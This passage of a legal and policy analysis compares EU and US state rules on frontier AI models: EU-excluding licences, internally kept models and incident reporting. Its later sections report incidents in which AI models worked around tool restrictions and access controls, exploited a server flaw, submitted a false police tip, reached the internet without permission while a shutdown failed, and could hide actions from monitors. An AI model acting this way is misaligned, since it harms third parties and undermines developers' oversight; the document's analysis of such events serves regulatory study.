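These powers give developers more reason to keep a model out of Europe than they had during the GovAI study. Before August, a developer could file a thin report and probably face only informal questions. Now it may have to defend that report under threat of a fine. So far, this does not seem to have deterred OpenAI, which was selling Astra in Europe within three weeks of the first requests. A smaller developer with few European customers might decide differently.

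The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though it says it prefers to begin with technical discussions. If it ever uses that power, researchers will need to distinguish models missing from the European market because of its orders from those that developers chose to withhold.

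## Open-weight licences that exclude the EU

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep Europeans out by refusing them accounts. It loses that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, because anyone can then copy the files and pass them on. After that, the developer can exclude a region only through the terms of its licence. Meta and the Chinese technology company Tencent have both released models whose licences exclude the EU.

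These licences could affect disclosure as well as access. The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, the European Commission may treat whoever brings the model into Europe as the provider, even if they know little about how the developer trained it.

### Who the licences exclude

Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from April 2025, use the same clause to withhold rights in multimodal models from individuals "domiciled in" the EU and companies with "a principal place of business" there. The clause applies only to these models, which can process images as well as text, and it exempts end users of products that contain them. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to follow the Llama 3.2 policy, so ignoring the policy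 would breach the licence.

What counts is where a user is based, and the model itself can run anywhere. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page explains the consequences:

| User | Position under Meta's terms |
|---|---|
| Company based mainly in the EU | No right to use the models |
| EU resident employed by a non-EU company | May use them for that job, but not for personal projects |
| Non-EU company with developers in an EU office | May use them, and the EU staff may work on them |
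| Non-EU subsidiary of an EU company | May use them if EU affiliates take no part in development or distribution |
| Non-EU company with customers in the EU | May sell them products that contain the models |

A company headquartered in Boston could therefore use engineers in Berlin to build an app on Llama 4 and then sell the app across Europe, but a competitor headquartered in Berlin could not.

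Tencent's terms are stricter. Its licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a model that generates three-dimensional objects, opens with a notice that it "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea" (Tencent, 2025). The licence also covers use through hosted services, so a company outside Europe probably could not offer the model to European customers online either. Tencent put the same notice on Hunyuan Image 3.0 in September 2025. The exclusion probably extends to some text models too, since the European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page lists Hunyuan-7B under Tencent's Hunyuan licence.

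The exclusion does not stop Europeans from downloading the files. The European Open Source AI Index records that Meta's API for Llama 4 is unavailable in the EU, but that the model is available through Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer. To enforce the exclusion, Meta would have to discover the breach and go to court.

### The companies' reasons

In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold future multimodal models from the EU to avoid penalties under the region's privacy rules, according to *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, which cites Axios. European regulators had said that Meta might be breaking those rules by training on data from Facebook and Instagram. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggested a different motive, the AI Act's transparency requirements, but this was the outlet's own inference.

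Training compute supports Meta's explanation. Meta let Europeans use its text-only Llama 3.1 models, the largest of which took nearly 4 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the AI Act's threshold for systemic-risk models. The Llama 4 models it withheld, Scout and Maverick, seem to have taken much less. Both have 17 billion active parameters, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 model card*, and Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. At six operations per active parameter per token, Scout would have taken about 4.1 × 10^24 operations and Maverick about 2.2 × 10^24.

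Those totals leave out the larger model that Meta used to teach the other two, and part of that model's total might count under EU rules. Even so, a company trying to avoid the Act's heaviest duties would have had more reason to withhold the largest Llama 3.1 model.

Meta probably did not exclude the EU to avoid describing its use of Facebook posts in the training data summary that the Act requires of all providers. That requirement also applies to text-only models, and Meta disclosed in Llama 4's model card that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

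Tencent gives no reason in its notice. As with Google's Gemini Spark, the AI Act cannot explain the whole exclusion, which also covers Britain and South Korea, where the Act does not apply. Privacy law is again a possible but unproven reason.

### Newer models

Meta seems to be moving away from these exclusions. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026)). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits.

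The terms of Muse Glimmer's licence do not necessarily apply to Muse Spark Open, a much larger multimodal model whose weights Meta released in October. Constantin (2026) argues in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the AI Act's open-source exemption rewards Meta for releasing this model while keeping its stronger Muse Wonder closed.

That reward may not materialise, because the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model 42 billion active parameters. The model would therefore pass 10^25 training operations after about 40 trillion tokens, roughly the number Meta used for Llama 4 Scout.

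Tencent was still excluding the EU in September 2025, though its terms for later models may differ.

### Who becomes the provider

Under the AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. This includes offering an API or uploading the weights to a public site for download in the EU.

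A model can also reach Europe indirectly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover a developer that supplies a model outside the EU to another company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. In the Commission's view, that sale also places the model on the EU market. Orrick notes that the Commission added this scenario only in the final version of the guidelines.

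The original developer is then the provider of the model by default, unless it has excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in products meant for the EU. If it has, the company that sells the product becomes the provider of the model.

That company appears to inherit all the duties. Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies a model has duties only for the modification, but the guidelines set no such limit for a company that brings in an excluded model. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

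Meta's clause probably fails the test, because Meta expressly allows non-EU companies to sell products containing its models in the EU. If the Boston company sold its app in Berlin, Meta would probably be the provider of the underlying model. Tencent's exclusion is much closer to what the Commission describes.

### A European start-up with an excluded model

Suppose a start-up in Lisbon builds a tool that reads photographs of damaged cars and writes reports for insurers. The tool uses a multimodal model from 2024 that was trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and whose licence, like Tencent's, excludes the EU entirely. The start-up downloads the weights from an overseas website and makes its first sale in January 2027.

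The model generates text and took more than 10^23 operations to train, so the Commission would normally consider it a general-purpose model. The start-up places it on the EU market with that first sale and, because the developer excluded the EU, becomes its provider. It must then produce:

- technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, for the AI Office to request
- information for other companies that build on the model
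- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the training data

The open-source exemption would remove the first two items, but the start-up cannot use it. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use the model, and the Commission rules out unfair discrimination by country of origin.

The start-up could run its own tests and work out the model's architecture from the files, but it could not discover which websites the developer copied or whether the developer respected copyright owners' opt-outs. For Llama 4, it would know the token counts and some broad categories of data, but the European Open Source AI Index found no datasheet or research paper.

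It would also have to comply immediately, because the grace period until August 2027 covers only models that were on the EU market before August 2025. The excluded model would not qualify unless someone had sold it there before then.

If training the model had taken 4 × 10^25 operations, the start-up would also face the duties for systemic-risk models. It would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. If the start-up had a turnover of €2 million, the Act would set the maximum fine at €15 million rather than 3% of turnover (€60,000), although the Commission would be unlikely to impose anything near the maximum.

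On paper, the guidelines can move disclosure duties from a developer that has the information to a company that does not. This should be rare in practice, because the exclusion that makes the start-up the provider also leaves it without a licence to use the model. If the developer gave it special permission to sell in Europe, the developer would no longer have clearly excluded the EU and would presumably become the provider again. A careful start-up would choose another model, so the rule should mainly affect companies that ignore the licence or never read it. No company is publicly known to have become a provider this way.

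The Commission had no easy alternative. Holding the original developer responsible in every case could have meant fining a company for sales it had forbidden. Holding nobody responsible would have let anyone sell products built on an excluded model without the required documentation. But the Commission's solution gives developers a lawful way to avoid EU disclosure while their models circulate unofficially in Europe. A developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from European users loses little by excluding the EU.

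The Commission published the final guidelines in July 2025, so neither Meta nor Tencent can have designed its original exclusion around them. Meta had been using its clause since September 2024, and Tencent's notice dates from January 2025 or earlier. A developer that adopted a similar exclusion now, after years of selling in Europe without restriction, would be a more likely case of regulatory arbitrage.

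### Refusing to sign the Code of Practice

Meta also refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

Later that month, xAI said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. It called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

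The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The list does not include Meta, Tencent, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

The Code is voluntary, but the legal duties come from the AI Act and still apply to companies that do not sign. These companies must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access. They also lose the chance to have commitments under the Code count in their favour when the Commission sets a fine.

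xAI's partial signature is therefore a poor way to avoid disclosing risks, since the chapter it accepted is the one that requires a risk framework and model reports. Meta has more freedom to choose what its safety documents look like, which could make them harder to compare with those of other developers. In return, it may have to answer more questions from the AI Office.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the provider and gives 8 April 2026 as the date the model entered the EU market. Meta says in the document that it has not signed the Code, but it publishes the summary because the Act requires it.

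Meta gives little detail in the summary. It reports using more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, audio, and images and video, drawn from public sources, outside suppliers and its own products. In the section for the most relevant websites that its crawlers copied, Meta names none and refers readers to its page for developers. Signing the Code might not have changed that answer, because signatories must provide the same summary under the Act.

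## Frontier models kept for internal use

California, New York and Illinois require a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff never has to publish this report, so the public may not know the model exists. Large developers must still tell regulators about the risks of using it, but they do so in confidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house, and some people think the companies should stop training new ones.

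### The models held back in 2026

Anthropic's "Model 2" is the clearest example of a model kept entirely inside a company. In August, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and tasks it carries out largely by itself. Anthropic had no plans to release the model, which it described as one of many exploratory versions (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

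Claude Mythos went to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, mainly so they could find and fix software security flaws. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for a shorter time because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August. In September, OpenAI prepared to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

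### What the laws require at each stage

| Stage | State laws, for a large developer | EU, for a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Safety framework; disclosure statement in New York and Illinois | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the compute threshold, if it is meant for the EU market |
| Internal use | Framework must cover the risks; confidential summaries to the state | Disputed |
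| Access for selected partners | Transparency report with risk summaries, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model | Probably the full duties once a commercial partner in the EU has access |
| Public release | Transparency report with risk summaries | Full duties if the release includes the EU |

Only California's law was in force when the companies made these decisions.

The state duties that bind developers of every size apply at all four stages, so a developer must report critical safety incidents that occur during internal use. A company could break the law by announcing that an unreleased model posed no such risk when its own tests showed the opposite, even if no outsider had used the model.

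In New York, a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. A developer that fails to file one risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The statement lists the company's owners and offices, so it would reveal nothing about an unreleased model.

### Does partner access count as deployment?

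*California SB 53* (2025) treats a frontier model as deployed once its developer lets a third party use, copy or change it, or combine it with other software. The definition requires neither a minimum number of users nor payment, so one outside customer is enough. It excludes access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same definition, and the Illinois General Assembly added "researching" the model to the exception.

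Anthropic's partners used Mythos to secure software, which is hard to describe as evaluating the model. Under California's definition, Anthropic therefore probably deployed Mythos as soon as the first partner could use it. If Mythos took more than 10^26 operations to train, as outsiders suspect, Anthropic had to publish the same transparency report as it would for a public launch. California accepts a system card in place of that report, and Anthropic already publishes system cards for its main models. Restricting the release to partners would therefore have been a poor way to avoid disclosure.

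A developer could use the exception for evaluation more broadly. Suppose it gives 40 banks access to a model, asks them for monthly feedback and calls the programme an evaluation, but the banks spend nine-tenths of their time looking for bugs in their own systems. The statutes do not specify whether the developer's purpose or the banks' purpose counts, so a regulator could dispute the label even though the developer collected feedback. Illinois's addition of "research" probably changes little, because it covers only research on the model. A laboratory that used the model to design proteins would not qualify.

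The statutes also do not define "third party". If a court treated a sister company as part of the developer, a conglomerate could use an unreleased model in all its businesses without publishing a transparency report.

The gap is bigger when a developer sells a model's work but keeps the model to itself. Mills reports that some people see this as a solution to the safety problem, since the most capable models would stay inside the companies and outsiders would benefit through products in fields such as science and mathematics. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to design drugs and sells the designs to a company in Lyon. The buyer never uses the model, so under the state laws the developer has not deployed it. But the European Commission may consider the model to be on the EU market, because the developer needed it to make a product for someone else.

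Replacing existing customers' access to the model with finished work could therefore be a form of regulatory arbitrage in the United States. The change would have to be real, because customers who could still send requests and receive the model's answers would probably be using the model, whatever the developer called the product.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a model that nobody sells?

The AI Act is less explicit about internal use than the state laws are. In the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. The question became more pressing in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the breach.

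The legal argument for coverage appears in detail in Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with the software and tools that let people use it. The main argument has three steps:

1. Staff seldom use a model by itself. They use it inside a system, such as a coding agent.
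2. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU, and this includes supplying the system for the provider's own use there.
3. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

If this is right, a Californian company that let engineers in an EU office use an unreleased coding agent could owe the Act's full duties for the agent's underlying model. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would, oddly, cover weak internal systems but miss the most capable ones.

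The best argument that the Act does not cover models kept for internal use starts with the article that sets its scope. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but to general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. The legislators used both phrases in the same sentence, so they presumably meant different things by them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

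Recital 97 also gives this side some support. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the next sentence, however, systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the exemption seems not to cover the most powerful models.

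The third step is the weakest part of the case for coverage. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article, as Pistillo acknowledges when discussing a different recital. The sentence about systemic-risk models has the same weakness.

The Act's research exemptions are narrower than they appear. One covers research, testing and development on a model before anyone puts it into service or on the market. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends once staff begin using the finished model for other work. Another covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo separates such research from product development by borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law between small, controlled experiments and work on a product. Under this distinction, a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can learn to detect deception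 would be exempt, but a model that helps engineers build the next commercial model would not. Pistillo concedes that the line is blurred, since some pure science is done at enormous scale and a general discovery may end up in a product.

The European Commission's position falls between the two. Its *General FAQ* treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Model 2's status would then depend on whether its coding and data generation were essential to the Claude products that Anthropic sells in Europe. Anthropic could argue that one of its released models would have done the same work a little more slowly. A cautious developer would plan according to the Commission's view, even though it does not bind the courts.

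Mythos raises a different problem because outsiders used it. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, questions whether the EU had any authority over the model and suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research before market release. That exemption looks doubtful where partners used the model to secure real software. It became harder to claim once Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5, since even free supply can place a model on the market. Anthropic might answer that helping a public agency is not a commercial activity.

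In practice, the Commission had little leverage in the spring. As of May, EU institutions had no access to Mythos despite four or five meetings between the Commission and Anthropic, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August, and the amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems did not change that date, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

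### What regulators learn in confidence

A large developer must explain in its public framework how it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around human oversight. But the law does not require the developer to publish its findings about a particular internal model. It sends the state a summary of those findings instead.

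*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck) mistakenly says that the public transparency report must include a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both statutes put that summary in a separate, confidential filing.

The statutes prescribe no format for the filing and require a summary of "any assessment", so a developer whose framework calls for few assessments will have little to send. In California, a developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree.

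Regulators might not share what they learn from the internal-use summaries. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies, but California's sharing clause covers incident reports and reports from employees and does not mention the summaries. If a summary revealed that an unreleased model had repeatedly evaded its developer's monitoring, California officials might know months before EU officials.

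The public could eventually learn a little more from New York and Illinois. New York's regulator will start publishing annual reports in 2028, and Illinois's will start by January 2029. These reports may include anything the regulator considers relevant to frontier model safety, while California's equivalent covers only critical safety incidents. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will also check whether large developers have sent their internal-use summaries, and the developers will have to publish the audit reports with redactions.

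The EU's AI Office may learn about internal models indirectly. Under the Code of Practice, a provider's report on a released model must describe how the provider has used that model to develop or oversee others. Pistillo notes that the report must also outline how the provider intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with help from other AI models. If Anthropic or OpenAI, both signatories, planned to use data from an unreleased model to improve a released one, it would probably have to tell the AI Office something about the plan.

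### Why developers hold models back

Developers kept models in-house long before these laws existed. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did in March 2023.

Safety is a plausible reason for the recent cases. GGI's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* points out that European guidance recommends staged access and vetted users as ways to reduce systemic risk, and Anthropic did much the same with Mythos. Laboratories also have security and competitive reasons to restrict access. Any outside user could misuse the model, and a rival that buys access can train its own model on the answers. A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself can also speed up its own research without helping anyone else's. Large models are also expensive to run, and chips that serve customers are not available for training. Demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI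 paused some new subscriptions.

The financial incentive mostly favours release. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and a company earns nothing from customers who cannot use its model. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Companies that already publish system cards would gain very little from avoiding one more transparency report, compared with the sales they would give up by withholding a model.

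There is no public evidence that either company held back a model to avoid disclosure, and Anthropic described Model 2 openly although it had no plans to release it. But even if both companies had good motives, the public still lacks the missing information. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would be more suspicious if a developer withdrew a model from its customers but kept selling them work done by the model, or renamed a customer programme an evaluation just before a report was due.

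## How four reporting regimes treat the AI incidents of autumn 2026

All four regimes require developers to report certain dangerous events, and the state laws apply this duty even to models used only inside the company. Two disclosures in autumn 2026 can be used to test how much the duty covers. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access without permission. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

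Neither company's disclosure seems to describe an event that California required it to report. The European definition is broader in most respects but probably excludes most of these events too.

A developer would have some discretion over an event closer to the reporting threshold. It could read the definition narrowly or decide late that it "knew" about the incident. In California, it might one day be able to report under an approved federal rule instead of the state one.

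### The two disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

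The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks and performing them on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page didn't describe a culprit. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

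The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it. The police learned about it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later (ABC News, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026).

OpenAI's incident happened during training. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes new controls, including a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also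 stopped giving frontier models internet access during training.

### California's four categories

Under SB 53, whose enacted text appears in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
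3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York and Illinois laws follow this definition closely, so the analysis below should largely carry over to them. But neither applies until 1 January 2027, so California's was the only state law that could have covered the two disclosures.

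California probably does not require a report of the police tip, because Haiku 4.5 is probably not a "frontier" model. Anthropic has not published its training compute, but such a small model very likely took fewer than the threshold of 10^26 operations. California encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving less powerful foundation models.

Even if Haiku 4.5 qualified as a frontier model, the first three categories would not apply, because nobody gained unauthorized access to its weights, nobody was hurt, and a single spam message is far from a catastrophe. The fourth category would not apply either, because it covers only deception of the developer, and the model's deceptive tip was directed at the police.

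Claude's use of link shorteners comes closer to being a reportable incident. A shortened link hides the real address, so it may get past a tool that blocks certain sites. A regulator could call this a deceptive technique for subverting Anthropic's controls. The regulator would also have to show that the behavior demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be very difficult if Claude was only trying to read a web page.

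OpenAI's incident is harder to classify. The company arguably lost control of the model for at least two and a half hours because the shutdown failed, but no injuries have been reported, which rules out the third category. Whether the fourth applies depends on how the model reached the internet and what it did there. A model can get past a restriction without deceiving anyone, for example by finding a gap in it. The argument for reporting would be much stronger if the model had disguised its activity to escape monitoring.

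OpenAI could still reply that a few hours of limited access did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Its pause of about 11 days shows that it took the incident seriously. But a careful company might pause before it knows how serious an incident is, so it would be unfortunate if regulators treated every precaution as an admission of serious risk.

The exception for evaluations is probably the part of the definition most open to regulatory arbitrage. A laboratory could add a few tests for deception to a long training run and label the whole run an evaluation designed to elicit deception. If the model later hid its actions from the laboratory's monitors, the laboratory could argue that it had nothing to report. A regulator could answer that most of the run had another purpose, but only if it found out about the incident.

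A company can read a definition narrowly without engaging in arbitrage. If it honestly concludes that an event falls outside all four categories, it has complied with the law, even if a court later disagrees. It breaks the law if it knows that an event qualifies and doesn't report it.

### The European definition

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

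- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Europe's reporting rule covers many events that California's law does not. If a chatbot persuaded a user to stop taking heart medication and the user ended up in hospital, the provider might have to report a serious incident in Europe. California would probably not require a report of the same injury, because the developer had not lost control of the model.

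Conversely, a model that deceived its developer about its ability to help make a biological weapon could trigger a report in California even if nobody was harmed, but the European definition generally requires actual harm or a breach of rights. A developer therefore cannot assume that an event it need not report under one regime is also exempt under the other.

The false tip did not injure anyone, damage property or disrupt infrastructure, so only the rights clause could arguably apply. A tip from Claude to Belgian police that falsely accused a named resident of Antwerp might have led to a breach of data protection law, but the Philadelphia message that Anthropic quoted did not name a suspect. The European duty also applies only to systemic-risk models, and it is not publicly known whether Haiku 4.5 is one.

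OpenAI's event has no reported consequence that fits the list either. It is also disputed whether the AI Act covers research models that a company uses only internally (see the previous section).

The Code of Practice complicates both cases. Its reporting deadlines vary by type of incident, and one type is a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights. The AI Act's own definition does not list such breaches separately. On a narrow reading, the Code sets a deadline only for breaches that also cause one of the Act's four outcomes. On a broader reading, its signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to report every serious breach.

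On the broader reading, the strongest candidate for reporting in the two disclosures is Claude's use of a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, though Anthropic could dispute that it was "serious". OpenAI's model left its closed environment, but it is unclear from public information whether it broke into anything. Both companies could therefore argue about whether the broader reading requires a report, and they would have little or nothing to report on the narrow reading.

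### How long a developer has to report

| Regime | Deadline | In force in autumn 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Yes |
| New York | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU, under the Code | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | Yes, for companies that signed |

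The Code also requires a signatory to send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). California lets a developer amend its first report but requires no follow-up.

This comparison assumes that OpenAI's event was reportable in all four jurisdictions, that all the laws were in force, and that OpenAI discovered the event on 20 September, the day the pause began. A report would have been due by 23 September in New York and, if the event counted as a cybersecurity breach, by 25 September in the EU. The deadline in California and Illinois would have been 5 October, four days after OpenAI resumed training its models.

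California's 24-hour rule requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, only if the event is already a critical safety incident. This limits its usefulness, because three of the four categories of incident require someone to have been harmed first. Suppose a frontier model sent police a false report of a gunman at a family's address. The family could be in immediate danger, but the rule would not apply unless the report also involved deceiving the developer or someone had already been hurt. Other laws might require a warning, and any responsible company would give one anyway.

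### When does a company "know"?

California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery of the incident, as the National Law Review explains. An analysis by the California State Assembly instead counts the 15 days from the incident itself. If the police tip had been reportable, a deadline counted from 18 July would have passed on 2 August, more than two months before Anthropic told the police. With a deadline counted from discovery, Anthropic would have been on time on 7 October if it had discovered the incident on or after 22 September.

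"Discovery" could also mean either the moment a company's software raises an alarm or the moment its lawyers conclude that the event meets the legal definition. In OpenAI's case, the alarm came within 15 minutes, but a legal analysis of whether the model's behaviour was deceptive and whether it materially increased catastrophic risk might take weeks.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to satisfy both SB 53 and the Code, staff first decide whether something is a safety incident using the company's own definitions, which are broader than the law's. They then investigate it, contain it and analyse whether any law requires a report. If so, the company gathers information from the investigation and sends it to the authorities within the deadline. OpenAI does not specify which of these steps starts the reporting period.

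That order makes sense to an engineer, since containing a model is more urgent than paperwork. But the company controls how quickly it reaches a legal conclusion. If the 15-day deadline runs only from that conclusion, the report could arrive six weeks after the alarm. No court has yet interpreted the clause, but a court would probably not let a company postpone discovery indefinitely by refusing to decide.

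New York's 72-hour deadline would leave much less time for argument, and its regulator could use its rulemaking power to define what counts as knowing. But a short deadline helps little if the developer has not noticed the incident.

Anthropic's earlier incidents show how easily that can happen. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the model's actions, but the search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator, Anthropic came across the missed transcripts and found a fourth case, dating from January (Anthropic's *alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*). Under a rule based on discovery, the reporting period would have started only in August, seven months after the incident.

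A deadline of this kind gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic went on to scan roughly 481 million transcripts, but a less careful developer could have scanned none and had nothing to report. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to monitor news reports, research and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. These measures would not have uncovered the Philadelphia tip, because the police did not know an AI model had written it.

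### Reporting under a federal rule instead

SB 53 allows a developer to follow a federal standard instead of California's incident reporting rules. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must first adopt a regulation that designates a particular federal law, regulation or guidance document. Under the section reproduced by CounselStack, the federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The federal standard need not require any report to California.

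The developer then declares to the Office that it intends to follow the federal rule. While it follows that rule, California treats it as complying with the state's incident reporting requirements. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks the state law. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and the Office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

There is no public sign that the Office has designated a federal rule. It has had few candidates, since the voluntary federal scheme covers early access to models rather than incident reports. Because a guidance document can qualify, a future voluntary scheme might too if it set suitable reporting standards. The proposed FRONTIER Act could also qualify if Congress passed it and the Office judged its requirements equivalent. Anthropic's briefing to the White House, however thorough, would not have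 satisfied SB 53, because no designated rule governed it.

A developer might prefer to report to a federal agency, regardless of the report's content, because it expects fewer questions or has a better relationship with that agency. California's officials might also never see the report, since the federal rule need not require a copy. The Office's annual summary covers only incidents it has reviewed itself, so California's figures could omit incidents reported under a federal rule.

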